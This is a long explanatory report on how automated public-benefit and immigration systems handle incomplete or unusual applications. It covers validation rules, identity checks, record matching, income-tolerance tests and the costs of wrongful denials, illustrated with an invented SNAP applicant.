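# Sending incomplete or unusual applications to caseworkers: safeguards in automated public services and how they fail

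## How an application moves through an automated public service

Public agencies use software to receive, check and decide applications for benefits, tax relief, visas and pensions. The software suits ordinary applications, in which the form is complete, the records agree and the rules give one answer. When documents arrive in an unexpected form or the applicant's circumstances do not fit the rules, it can refuse someone who qualifies. The main safeguard is escalation, which means passing the case to a caseworker before the agency issues a decision. A caseworker is an official who can decide an application, ask questions about it and correct its record. A decision is fully automated if the agency issues it without anyone looking at the case.

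Two kinds of application need to be escalated, and the caseworker has to handle them differently. An incomplete application lacks an answer, document or record that the software expects, so the caseworker has to obtain it or establish that it does not exist. An unusual application is complete, but its facts are rare, or the people who wrote the rules or gathered past cases for a statistical model did not foresee them. Asking for more documents does little to resolve an unusual application, so the caseworker has to exercise judgement.

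Carmen Ortiz Bello is an invented applicant who qualifies for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food benefit that the states administer. Her application is incomplete because she has no address to give; since losing her flat, she has slept at friends' homes and in her car. The application is also unusual because her surname is two words without a hyphen, and her catering shifts bring in $1,200 in a busy week and nothing in a slack one.

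### From form to appeal

An application passes through intake, an identity check, record matching, eligibility rules or a model score, a decision, a notice and, if the applicant contests the result, an appeal. Researchers at Georgetown University interviewed 24 leaders from seven American states about these systems for Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025). A state's system usually combines many products, some decades older than others.

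Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a household may file a SNAP application immediately if it has a name, an address and a signature. The interview and proofs can come later, and the Alabama Department of Human Resources instructs its staff to tell households that they may file an incomplete application. Carmen's obstacle is the address. Under the Missouri Department of Social Services' *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Manual*, a form without an address does not count as an application, even if the applicant is homeless. A mailing address is enough, but staff cannot enter a description such as "down by the bridge" in the system's address screens. If Carmen left a phone number, staff should try to call her. They can suggest General Delivery, under which the post office holds her mail, or let her use one of the agency's offices as a mailing address if she agrees to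 come in and check for mail.

Next, Carmen has to prove who she is. Many states ask applicants to create an online account, and some also make them verify their identity through a commercial or government service, or against motor vehicle records. Suppose her driving licence gives her surname as "Ortiz Bello", but her former landlord's credit report gives it as "Bello", with Ortiz as a middle name. A program that requires identical surnames will find no match.

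Record matching compares Carmen's statements with outside sources. According to Digital Government Hub, these commonly include Equifax's Work Number, a commercial database of jobs and pay, along with Social Security records, citizenship checks and lists of people who receive benefits in other states. Several states also keep a master person index, a database that links each applicant's single record to every program they apply to. With the index, Carmen doesn't have to repeat her information, but a mistake in her record, such as a merger with another C. Bello's, can carry over from food assistance to health insurance.

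The system then tests the assembled facts, including Carmen's earnings, against the program's conditions. Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in 2013. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that MiDAS averaged a claimant's whole income instead of looking at individual paychecks, and that it flagged even minor discrepancies as fraud and gave the claimant ten days to follow up. If Carmen earns $1,200 in each of four weeks and nothing in the next eight, her average is $400 a week. A system that applies this average to all twelve weeks finds $400 of undeclared income in each of the eight weeks for which she truthfully reported none. Michigan's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. MiDAS had other faults too, so this figure does not measure the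 effect of averaging alone.

In the systems that Digital Government Hub describes, the software makes an initial determination and a caseworker makes the final one. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that under MiDAS, by contrast, claimants could get a person to look at their case only by appealing to an administrative law judge. She said even this review meant little because nobody could explain the system's findings.

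After the decision and before any appeal, the applicant receives a notice, a letter or message that gives the result and the reason. An applicant who cannot understand the reason can hardly contest the decision. According to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*, reviewers in the state count a denial as an error if the notice is unclear or does not match the case record, even if the denial itself was correct.

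### Five ways out of the software

Automated processing of a case can end in approval, denial, a request for information, escalation, or expiry at a deadline. A request for information keeps the case open but sets a deadline, and the case expires if the information doesn't arrive by then. Escalation puts the case in a queue, where it waits for a caseworker to review it.

Software escalates a case only if someone has specified when it must. This condition, called the escalation threshold, can be a tolerance for spelling differences in a name match, a model score, or a plain instruction such as "earnings differ from week to week by more than half". Leaving the threshold out is also a design decision, because the case then takes one of the other four exits. The possibilities for Carmen are as follows.

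| Stage | Her difficulty | Likely exit without escalation | A condition that would bring in a caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | No address | Expiry | The form has a name and telephone number but no address |
| Identity check | Surname differs between two records | Repeated requests for information | Birth date and Social Security number agree, surname does not |
| Record matching | A payroll database still lists a job that has ended | Request for pay stubs she may not have | Applicant and database disagree about current work |
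| Rules or score | The average hides her empty weeks | Denial | Weekly earnings vary beyond a set share |
| Decision | The system has no reply to its last request | Denial | Any refusal for a missing paper |
| Notice | She collects mail every second week | Expiry | A warning letter comes back or goes unanswered |
| Appeal | The refusal already stands | Wait for a hearing | New evidence arrives before the hearing |

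The appeal belongs in the table with a reservation, because it comes too late to prevent the refusal. A caseworker can only correct the agency's first decision, and Carmen has to ask for that review herself.

Carmen's application could be denied on two kinds of legal grounds. A denial on the merits means the agency found that she does not meet the conditions, for example because her income is too high. A procedural denial follows a missing document or a missed interview or deadline, and the agency makes no finding that she is ineligible. The State of Connecticut's *Application Process* requires applicants to complete and file the form, attend an interview and verify the required information, and instructs staff to deny the application if the household "refuses to cooperate" with any of these. Carmen never received the letter, but her case file may show only that she did not reply, in which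 case the agency cannot distinguish her from someone who read it and chose not to respond.

British statisticians face a similar ambiguity. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, estimates fraud from a sample of claims. According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), when a claimant does not supply the evidence reviewers request and the claim ends, the statisticians assume fraud, then check four months later for new evidence. DWP recently began removing the assumption for people who return to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and provide the evidence. This change lowered its fraud estimate for the year ending in 2025 by £130 million.

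A wrongful denial is the refusal of someone who qualifies. Carmen qualifies, so a procedural denial would be wrongful even if every official had followed the manual. A wrongful approval is the approval of someone who does not qualify. If Carmen had taken a well-paid permanent job in the meantime and the payroll database had not yet been updated, the software might grant her the benefit even though she no longer qualified.

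### Three kinds of software

Fixed rules are conditions that a programmer writes out, such as granting a set amount to a household with a certain number of members and a certain countable income. The same facts always give the same result, and an official with access to the code can trace that result to a particular condition. Many states keep these conditions in a rules engine, a component separate from the application form and the case files. The weak point is the translation of law into code. Digital Government Hub recounts that in 2023, systems in 29 states were found to be checking public health insurance renewals for the household as a whole instead of for each person, as required, and hundreds of thousands of children wrongly lost coverage. Fixed rules also don't indicate uncertainty, so the result for Carmen's averaged income looks as definite as the result for a clerk on a monthly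 salary.

Designers fit a statistical model to past files whose outcomes they know. For a new file, the model outputs a probability *p*, for example that the case contains a payment error. The agency chooses a threshold *t* and sends the file to a caseworker whenever *p* is at least *t*. If *p* is 0.35 for Carmen's file, it goes to a caseworker when *t* is 0.30 but not when *t* is 0.40. That probability depends on how the model groups her with earlier applicants, few of whom may have had her combination of name, work and housing.

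Language models are also statistical, but their designers train them on very large amounts of text to produce text. Agencies want them because they can extract dates and amounts from papers that arrive in an unexpected form, such as a photographed pay stub or a handwritten letter from an employer. But they can also invent or misread a figure, and the error looks like any other figure once it is in the record. Agencies can also chain the three kinds together, so that a language model extracts the figures from Carmen's pay stubs, fixed rules calculate her benefit, and a statistical model determines whether anyone checks the calculation.

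In 2026 American benefit systems still make most decisions by fixed rules, some of which run on mainframes in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Statistical models mostly select cases for people to review. APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy* reports that 21 of 38 state agencies surveyed in May and June 2026 were using predictive analytics to identify high-risk cases. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, while staff make the decisions. Language models are newer to this work. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. In October 2026 Google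 launched a preview of a government platform that can classify pay stubs, tax forms and leases and check their arithmetic. MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026) lists the federal health department and Missouri among the first users, but because the platform is a general one, this is weak evidence that they use it on benefit cases.

Officials generally present these tools as a way to escalate cases to staff. Washington State's proposed pilot, for instance, would flag SNAP cases for human review and leave eligibility decisions to staff, the state's social services secretary told TVW's *Inside Olympia* (2026). She said the aim was to lower the state's payment error rate. Such flags direct caseworkers to the files most likely to raise that rate, so whether they help an applicant depends on which errors the rate counts.

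### What each mistake costs

If the agency wrongly refuses her, Carmen goes without food money or buys food with her savings for a deposit on a room. Winning later does not undo this harm, and Axios notes that people wrongly denied can go months without compensation even if they regain eligibility. A wrongful approval gives the household more money for a time, though it may later owe a debt, and the loss comes out of the agency's budget.

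The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates how much it overpays, but its estimates miss the losses of people it wrongly turns away when they apply. The British government put benefit overpayments at 3.2% of spending, or £9.9 billion, in 2025–26, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* records that the national auditor qualified its opinion on the department's 2024–25 accounts because of fraud and error, for the 37th year. The DWP bases its estimates on a sample of claims in payment, 13,043 of them in the latest round. The sample can reveal underpayments to people who already receive a benefit, but it can't include people who were turned away at the start, because they have no claim in payment.

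The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 ends full federal funding of SNAP benefits and, from the 2028 fiscal year, ties each American state's share of the funding to its payment error rate. According to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026), a state will pay nothing if its rate is below 6%, and 5, 10 or 15% of the benefits as the rate rises, with a temporary exemption for states with the very highest rates. The national rate for 2025 was 10.62%, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026).

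The payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments to households on the program. The Hamilton Project's *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* points out that wrongly rejecting an eligible applicant does not count towards this rate, while a procedural mistake in approving an otherwise eligible family can sometimes make the family's entire allotment count as error. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service counts wrongful refusals in a separate case and procedural error rate, calculated from households that a state denied, suspended or removed. Only the payment error rate affects the size of a state's bill.

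Suppose that Carmen's benefit would be $200 a month and that *q* is the probability that she qualifies. Approving her adds an expected (1 − *q*) × $200 to the state's payment errors, or $10 if *q* = 0.95. Denying her adds nothing, whatever *q* is. An official who considered only the payment error rate would therefore deny her even when 95% sure that she qualified. Caseworkers may not act on this incentive, since they also answer to the law, to appeals and to their own consciences. Escalating her case lets the agency find out whether she qualifies before it decides, but this takes a caseworker's time. The same Act cuts the federal share of the states' administrative costs from 50% to 25%, so an hour spent on her file will cost the state 50% more.

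## Forms, documents and identity checks that stop an application early

An online form usually checks an applicant's entries against validation rules before the agency receives them. These rules catch real mistakes, such as a Social Security number with a missing digit, so a caseworker doesn't have to write and ask for the correct number. But if a rule prevents an applicant from submitting the form, the agency has no application to escalate to a caseworker, and the applicant has no filing date and no refusal to appeal.

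### What the software tests

The simplest rule checks for empty required fields. If it finds one, the software usually highlights the field and disables the submit button. Designers can require more than the law does. An applicant may file for SNAP with only a name, an address and a signature, so a portal that also requires an employer's telephone number blocks an application that the office would have to accept on paper. The applicant could get past the rule by typing ten zeros, but this would put a false number in the record.

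Programmers often write rules about permitted characters as patterns. The pattern `^[A-Za-z]+$` allows only one or more unaccented letters. It accepts "Bello" but rejects "Ortiz Bello" because of the space, "O'Neill" because of the apostrophe and "Núñez" because of the accented letters. Some programs show an error message, while others delete the character. Carmen Ortiz Bello can then submit the form as "OrtizBello", but the identity check may find nobody of that name.

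A date rule can check that a date exists, but not that it is the right one. If Carmen was born on 4 July and puts the day first in a form that expects the month first, the software records 7 April. Such a swap produces a different valid date on the 132 days of the year when the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month number. From the 13th of a month onwards, the swap gives a month that does not exist, and the software rejects the entry. Address rules often compare the entry with a postal database or require a street number. Carmen's General Delivery address has no street number, so a rule that requires one would block it.

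Upload rules limit the type and size of a file. A portal that takes only PDF files rejects the photograph of a pay stub on Carmen's phone. Depending on the design, she either can't continue or can submit the form without the pay stub, and her file then shows a missing document. In an opinion piece about his state's benefit portals, Timothy Scott, a social work professor at Central Connecticut State University, imagines a disabled veteran whose upload freezes because his prepaid data has run out. In his example, the eligibility system records only that the document is missing. Scott has no figures on how often this happens.

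If the upload succeeds, software may try to read the document. It finds the document in the image, straightens it, converts the print into text and compares the text with the form. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), an industry association's testing standard, distinguishes two errors that can affect an honest applicant. In a failure to acquire, the software does not get a good enough image, and a better photograph may solve the problem. In a false rejection, the software has an image of a genuine document but refuses it. Another photograph may not help, so a caseworker needs to look at the document. Some document readers also give each item they extract a confidence score, and an agency can send items with low scores to a caseworker.

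For a face check, the applicant takes a selfie, and the software calculates how similar it is to the photo on the document. It accepts the applicant if the similarity score is above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine applicants. Many products add a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is filming a living person rather than a printed photo or a recording. Applicants who fail can usually try again a few times. After that, the service may lock the account or send them elsewhere.

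### Blank fields on immigration forms

A required-field rule can do the same damage without a computer. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles asylum applications and many visa petitions, used to reject filings with "any blank fields or spaces", according to the agency's announcement in LexisNexis' *USCIS Reaches Settlement Agreement in No Blank Space Rejection Policy Case* (2021). An applicant with no middle name could therefore have the form returned for leaving that box empty. USCIS staff handled these forms, but the policy required them to reject any with a blank, so human review did not protect applicants.

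Applicants brought a class action, *Vangala v. USCIS*, and in December 2020 the agency agreed to suspend the policy for asylum applications and U visa petitions, which are for victims of certain crimes. In April 2021 it returned to its pre-October 2019 rejection criteria, according to Ashoori Law's *USCIS Confirms Elimination of “Blank Space” Criteria*. A federal court approved a settlement that July. The American Immigration Lawyers Association's *Featured Issue* counts 43,500 asylum applications and 17,000 U visa petitions among the rejected filings.

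Under the settlement, USCIS treats these applications as filed on the day the applicant first submitted them. The date matters because people normally have to apply for asylum within a year of arriving in the United States. Someone who applied in the eleventh month and got the form back in the thirteenth because of an empty box would otherwise have missed the deadline. To get the earlier date, applicants had to resubmit by 20 July 2022, according to Mondaq's *Settlement Agreement Reached in No Blank Space Rejection Policy Case*.

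The total of about 60,000 is probably too low. The parties acknowledge in the settlement agreement that USCIS may have rejected other filings that it could not identify (Northwest Immigrant Rights Project, 2021). The total is also a count of returned forms, and some of the people who sent them would have lost on the merits anyway. The settlement bars USCIS from adopting a similar policy for its other forms unless a statute or a lawfully made regulation allows it (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *USCIS rejecting certain application forms for incompleteness*).

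### Valid answers to badly worded questions

An applicant can fill in every box in the right format and still give a wrong answer because the question was unclear. The best evidence of what happens next comes from Brazil's social security institute, INSS, which pays pensions, maternity pay and benefits for surviving relatives. *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), by INSS's internal auditors, examines its automated decisions.

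When people apply to INSS online, they answer additional questions and can attach documents in labelled slots. Software compares the combination of answers, attachments and official records with stored scenarios. Depending on the scenario, it asks for more documents, sends the case to a caseworker, passes it to the benefits system for a decision, or denies it immediately. The auditors found 623 scenarios for the benefits they examined, 536 of them active. INSS had no document describing them all, and its database listed only a code and a name for each, so the auditors couldn't use it to tell which answers led to a denial.

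Between January and June 2025 the software decided 543,419 applications for the six benefits in the audit and denied 280,231 of them. The auditors took 261 denials of pensions, maternity pay, survivors' pensions and a benefit for prisoners' families, and compared the applicants' answers with their attachments and with the national register of contributions. They found contradictions in 120 files, and in 110 of those, or 42.14% of the 261 denials, the contradictory answers had affected the decision.

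In one of these cases, a person applied for a survivor's pension in March 2025 and said on the form that they were applying as someone's representative. The next questions were "What is your relationship to the deceased person?" and whether "you" had a disability. The representative answered about themselves, saying that they were a child of the deceased, over 21, and had no disability. An adult child without a disability doesn't qualify, so the software denied the pension. But the pension was for the deceased's 11-year-old child, whose details and documents were already in the file. The auditors observed that in such cases a representative could get a proper assessment only by giving untrue answers.

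Other questions caused similar problems. Applicants answered "yes" when asked whether children aged one, nine and twelve were emancipated, meaning legally independent before adulthood. Some people said they had no proof of living with the deceased as a couple, then attached documents in the slot for that proof. The software did not read the attachments or send the case to a caseworker, yet some denial letters told applicants that their documents did not prove the relationship.

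The auditors also looked at 36 denials of a special pension for children with congenital Zika syndrome. One question on the form was "Optou pelo B60?" ("Did you opt for B60?"). B60 is the institute's internal code for that pension, and 24 of the 36 families answered no.

The maternity pay files allow a small comparison between two designs. In 26 of them, the applicant had misunderstood her category of insured worker, but the mistake did no harm because the software took the category from the contribution register. Two other women answered "no" when asked whether they had stopped working from the birth or another qualifying event. The register showed that both had stopped, but the software did not check it for this question and denied both applications. One woman applied again and received the benefit after a caseworker looked at her case. The other would have been refused anyway because she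 was not insured at the time. Brazil's federal comptroller had criticised the same question in 2023.

The 110 files therefore can't all be counted as wrongful denials. Given accurate answers, the software could have approved the application, asked for documents or sent the case to a caseworker, and some of these people would still not have qualified. Of the 261 applicants, 78 had applied again, and 15 of them had the denial reversed, in every case after manual processing. This probably understates the errors, because most applicants hadn't reapplied. The audit's breakdown by benefit is also inconsistent, since it reports contradictions in 37 survivor's pension files but says that contradictory information determined 46 denials. The report gives no margin of error, so the 42% can't simply be applied to all 280,231 denials.

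The auditors made twelve recommendations, which INSS accepted with a 180-day deadline. They want INSS to rewrite the questions in plain language, test the wording with users, document every scenario and apply the minimum age for emancipation automatically. They also want applications from rural workers with unconfirmed periods of work to go to a caseworker. INSS's own rules already required this, but the auditors found nine such applications that the software had denied without asking for documents or referring them to a caseworker.

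INSS's only performance indicator for the software was the share of applications decided automatically, which it wanted to raise to 55% by the end of 2025. Denials and approvals counted equally towards this target. The auditors also recommended indicators that separate the two and track repeat applications and reversals.

### How often identity checks reject the right person

Most agencies that use online identity checks buy them from private companies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the American government's sign-in service, Login.gov, tested five of these products on 3,991 people between August 2023 and April 2024. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, using animal names in place of the vendors' names. For each product, participants used their own phones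 to photograph their identity card and take a selfie. The researchers counted how often each product rejected a genuine person with a matching document, whichever part of the process caused the rejection.

| Product | Genuine people rejected | Margin (percentage points) | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ± 4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ± 7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ± 4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
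| Dingo | 15.8% | ± 5.5 | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ± 8.2 | None |

The researchers set one margin for each product to allow for chance. They redrew their sample at random 1,000 times, each time recording the largest amount by which any group's rejection rate moved from its original value, and used these movements to set the margin. They called a product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside it. Rates for small groups vary more by chance, which widens the margin for every group. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants, and its rejection rates for Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog were all close to the upper limit but within it.

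"None" in the last column is thus weak evidence of equal treatment. Marmot could have rejected 14.9% of one group, 42% above its average of 10.5%, and still have passed. Guidelines from NIST, the federal standards body, are stricter. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, they allow no group's error rate to be more than 25% worse than the population's, which would limit Marmot to about 13.1%.

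NIST also requires that a face matcher wrongly reject fewer than 5% of genuine users while accepting no more than one impostor in 10,000. The GSA rates are higher partly because they cover the whole process. If the document check, the liveness check and the face matcher each wrongly rejected 5% of genuine users, independently of one another, together they would reject about 14% (1 − 0.95³). That is close to the figures for three of the five products.

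These rates may be too low for the general public, because the researchers left out everyone who gave up partway through. But participants never learned whether they had passed, so the study doesn't show how many rejected people would have succeeded on another try. GSA called the results preliminary, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024), and planned a fuller report for 2025 on which step causes the rejections and whether people with cheaper phones fail more often.

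The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the steps separately in 2025, and the document checks did badly. It gave seven products fraudulent identity documents and genuine ones from Maryland and California. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that the products rejected between 0.6% and more than 97% of the genuine documents, and that four of the seven missed the department's minimum standard. The standard was 10%, according to Microblink, one of the vendors. The product that rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents also accepted 13.8% of the fraudulent ones, so an agency using it would need another defence against fraud. Because the genuine documents came from only two states, the test doesn't show how these products treat foreign passports or licences from elsewhere.

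Face matching went better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that DHS tested 16 products on 1,632 volunteers. Ten met all the minimum standards, and five met stricter goals. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that some of the others had trouble before comparing any faces, when they tried to crop the photo from the identity document.

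The applicant's age and phone may matter too. Paravision, another vendor, says DHS found higher error rates among older users for some "active" liveness checks, which ask users to perform an action such as turning their head. Paravision had an interest in mentioning this finding because it was promoting a passive system, which requires no such action. In an earlier round of tests, DHS found that error rates varied significantly by smartphone model, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. If Carmen fails because of an old camera and her file records only "identity not verified", a caseworker can't tell from the file whether she is an impostor.

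Some people have difficulty taking a usable photograph for an identity check. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) reports interviews with 16 blind and low-vision people about identity checks for American government services. They described inaccessible screens, relying on someone else for help, and repeated requests to verify themselves. Sixteen interviews are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that some blind and low-vision people need another way to prove who they are.

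### Accepting an application with a defect

A form can accept a defective application and flag the defect for a caseworker instead of blocking it. The simplest way is to replace the error message with a warning. Carmen's form could warn her that surnames don't usually contain a space, then let her confirm that hers does and submit the form. A warning works less well when the applicant has misunderstood the question. The representative in the Brazilian pension case would probably have confirmed that they were over 21, because they were. That question needs new wording, or a check against the child's date of birth before the software denies the application.

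Another option is an "I cannot provide this" answer. It shows the caseworker that the applicant didn't overlook the field, and it would have let asylum seekers distinguish a middle name they didn't have from one they forgot to enter. But applications with this answer have to go to a caseworker. INSS let applicants say that they had lived with someone as a couple but had no documents to prove it. The auditors found that one application with this answer, made by a parent on behalf of a prisoner's child, was denied automatically.

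A free-text box would let Carmen explain that she sleeps at friends' homes and will collect her mail from the agency's office. Fixed rules can't do much with such a sentence, so the box is useful only if filling it in sends the application to a caseworker, as it does on German tax returns. Reviewing these entries takes staff time, and some people will fill in the box when they have nothing unusual to report.

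The main alternative to online identity checks is to let people prove who they are in person. An official can examine a worn licence that a camera has failed to read. Login.gov completed a pilot of in-person checks in March 2024, according to Biometric Update's *US congressional investigator specifies Login.gov’s persistent technical issues*, but that doesn't show that more people got through. In-person checks also require travel, which may be hard for someone who is ill or lives far from an office. Fatima and colleagues defend online checks on similar grounds, arguing that an error rate above 10% looks high but the alternatives can be less convenient or more open to fraud.

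When a form fails one of these checks, the agency can still use the date the applicant first submitted it as her filing date and give her time to fix the defect, as USCIS eventually agreed to do for the forms it had returned. For SNAP, the first month's benefit generally runs from the date of application. If Carmen would receive $200 for a full 30-day month and a rejected address delays her filing from the 1st to the 16th, she loses about $100, even if a caseworker approves her as soon as the form arrives.

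## Missing, outdated or conflicting records

The outside records an agency checks can disagree with a truthful application, because the organisations that hold them collect information for their own purposes and on their own timetables. When the software searches for the applicant's record, it can also miss it or pick the wrong one.

### Linking two records

Exact matching requires identical fields, so it works well when both records contain a correctly typed Social Security number but fails on Carmen's differing surnames. Approximate matching allows some difference. A simple version counts the single-character edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) needed to turn one name into the other. Turning "Ortiz Bello" into "Bello" takes six edits, while turning "Bello" into "Bella" takes one. A program that allows up to two edits would treat Carmen's records as belonging to different people,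 but Ms Bello and Ms Bella as possibly the same woman.

A more careful method weighs each field by how strongly a match on it suggests that two records belong to the same person. Suppose the agency looks for Carmen in a register of a million vehicle owners that has no Social Security numbers. Suppose also that two records of the same person agree on the date of birth 97% of the time, and records of two different people agree once in 20,000. A matching date then multiplies the odds that the record is hers by 0.97 × 20,000, or 19,400. If first names agree 95% of the time for the same person and once in 100 for different people, the name "Carmen" multiplies the odds by another 95. The differing surname divides them by about ten, if one person in ten appears under two surnames. Multiplying the starting odds of one in a million by all three factors gives about 0.18 to 1, a probability of about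 16%. A register of that size will often contain another Carmen with the same birth date.

If addresses agree 80% of the time for the same person and once in 10,000 times for strangers, a matching address multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person by 8,000. This would raise Carmen's probability above 99.9%, but she has no address to compare, so it stays at 16%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the fields are independent, but first names and surnames are not. Even with different figures, people with fewer details on file will generally get weaker matches.

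An agency can handle weak matches by setting two thresholds. The software links pairs of records that score above the upper threshold and rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and a caseworker compares the rest. With only one threshold, the software links or rejects every doubtful pair without anyone checking it. If the software misses Carmen's record, her file shows no record. If it links her to the other Carmen, her file shows a car or a wage that isn't hers, and she appears to have given a false answer.

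### When the record is absent or old

If the software finds no wages for Carmen, she may be out of work. But her employer may pay in cash or not report to that database, or the software may have failed to link her record, so the empty result neither confirms nor contradicts her statement. The agency can accept what she says or ask for something she is likely to have, such as a text message from the caterer listing her shifts.

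An old record needs a different response because it may once have been correct. The agency should check its date and get a newer record before asking Carmen to explain anything. It can do this only if the software stores the date along with the amount. The U.S. Digital Service's *Wage matching*, a guide from the federal government's technology team for diagnosing problems in state systems, starts with questions about whether the state uses stored income records and how old they can be.

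Averages can make even a recent record out of date. Suppose Carmen's four weeks at $1,200 all fall in January, and in March she applies for a benefit that depends on her current monthly income. She truthfully reports zero, but a state that has only her quarterly total will average it to $1,600 a month.

When two current sources disagree, the agency first needs to determine whether the difference would change the decision. Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes, has a formal test for this.

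### The Medicaid test with numbers

Federal rules require a state to evaluate promptly whether information it obtains may affect someone's eligibility, according to eCFR's *Use of information and requests of additional information from individuals*. The state compares the income the applicant reports with the figure in an electronic source. According to the text FindLaw reproduces, it must treat the two as "reasonably compatible" if both are at or below the income limit or both are above it. The state must seek more information if the figures are not compatible, and it may not demand documents if they are.

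*Reasonable Compatibility Examples*, from Arizona's Medicaid agency (AHCCCS), describes a single 40-year-old man who applied in January 2014. He reported an income of $1,150 a month, the state's database showed $1,220, and the income limit was $1,274. He qualified on either figure, so the $70 difference did not matter.

A case is harder when the applicant's own figure is below the limit but the database figure is above it. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Reasonable compatibility policy presents an opportunity to streamline Medicaid* explains that a state can set a tolerance for such cases, as a percentage or a dollar amount, and need not reconcile differences within it. *Reasonable compatibility scenarios* (2019), from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, uses 10% as an example. North Carolina's manual, NCDHHS's *MA 3310*, sets 20%.

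The table uses Arizona's 2014 limit of $1,274. The first row is Arizona's example and the others are invented. The difference is expressed as a share of the database figure.

| Stated income | Database income | Difference | With a 10% tolerance | With a 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,150 | $1,220 | 5.7% | Approve, both below the limit | Approve |
| $300 | $1,200 | 75% | Approve, both below the limit | Approve |
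| $1,200 | $1,300 | 7.7% | Approve, within the tolerance | Approve |
| $1,200 | $1,400 | 14.3% | Seek more information | Approve, within the tolerance |
| $0 | $1,600 | 100% | Seek more information | Seek more information |
| $1,300 | $1,350 | 3.7% | Over the limit for this group | Over the limit for this group |

The second applicant's figures are far apart, but the state approves him without asking him for more information because neither figure would disqualify him. If the state had flagged every difference above 10%, it would have sent him an unnecessary letter. The fourth applicant gets coverage immediately in one state but a request for information in another, with the same income and records.

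A percentage limit on income differences also needs a defined base. If someone reports $1,200 and the database shows $1,330, the $130 difference is 10.8% of the reported income but 9.8% of the database income. With a 10% limit, the system would send a letter if it divided by the reported income but approve the application if it divided by the database income.

The tolerance leads to some wrongful approvals. If it is set at 10% of the database figure, someone who reports exactly $1,274 could pass with a database income of up to about $1,415. If the database is right, the state has insured a person who earns about $141 a month too much to qualify. The tolerance also lets the state avoid questioning everyone whose pay varies a little from month to month.

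Carmen reports zero income in March, so the difference is always 100% of the database figure. No percentage tolerance can cover that, so the state has to hear from her. Missouri Family Support Division's *Reasonable Compatibility* instructs staff to obtain clarification when a statement of zero income and the electronic record lead to different results, and to use pay stubs over the electronic source when the two disagree. Carmen's own papers could therefore resolve the discrepancy.

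CMS gives states several options when the figures conflict. They can enrol the applicant on her stated income and resolve the difference afterwards, or ask her to explain it and accept a reasonable answer, such as a recent cut in hours. They need further verification only if the explanation is inadequate. The Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing's *Reasonable Compatibility Tip Sheet* (2021) also distinguishes a tolerable difference from a "reasonable explanation" for a larger one. An explanation is easier to give than a document, especially for someone who has to prove that a job ended. Enrolling her first also gives her insurance during the inquiry, though the state may pay for someone who does not qualify.

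These protections still depend on the applicant hearing from the agency. The Florida Department of Children and Families tells its staff to deny an application if the requested verification does not arrive. States also have considerable freedom to design the process. According to CMS (2024), they must write down their verification policies and submit them on request, but the plan doesn't need federal approval. A separate CMS bulletin covers applicants for whom no third-party data source exists.

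### Testing the household instead of the person

A state must try to renew Medicaid coverage from the records it already has before it asks the family for anything. It must do this separately for each person, because children and adults have different income limits. In 2023, systems in 29 states were found to be testing whole households instead, a fault that no tolerance for differences between records would have prevented.

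Suppose a mother and her six-year-old son have a household income of $2,000 a month, and the state's wage record matches what she reported. The income limit is $1,600 for her and $3,500 for him. The son qualifies on that record, so the state should renew his coverage automatically and contact the family only about his mother. But if the program renews automatically only when everyone in the household passes, the state sends a form covering both of them. If she doesn't return it, perhaps because she knows she earns too much, her son loses his insurance as well.

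The records in this example are complete, current and consistent, so the software has no doubtful match or conflict to escalate. A caseworker who rechecked the mother's wages would find nothing wrong. To catch the fault, someone would have to compare the program's logic with the law, or notice that the state was closing the cases of children whose recorded income was well below the limit.

### Treating a mismatch as fraud

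Under Medicaid's test, the agency asks the applicant about a conflict between records. Gilman (2020) explains in *How algorithms intended to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor* that a conflict led straight to an accusation in Michigan's MiDAS system, which compared claimants' information with federal, state and employer records. A conflict doesn't establish that the claimant lied, because the employer may have entered the wrong week or the claimant may have misread the question.

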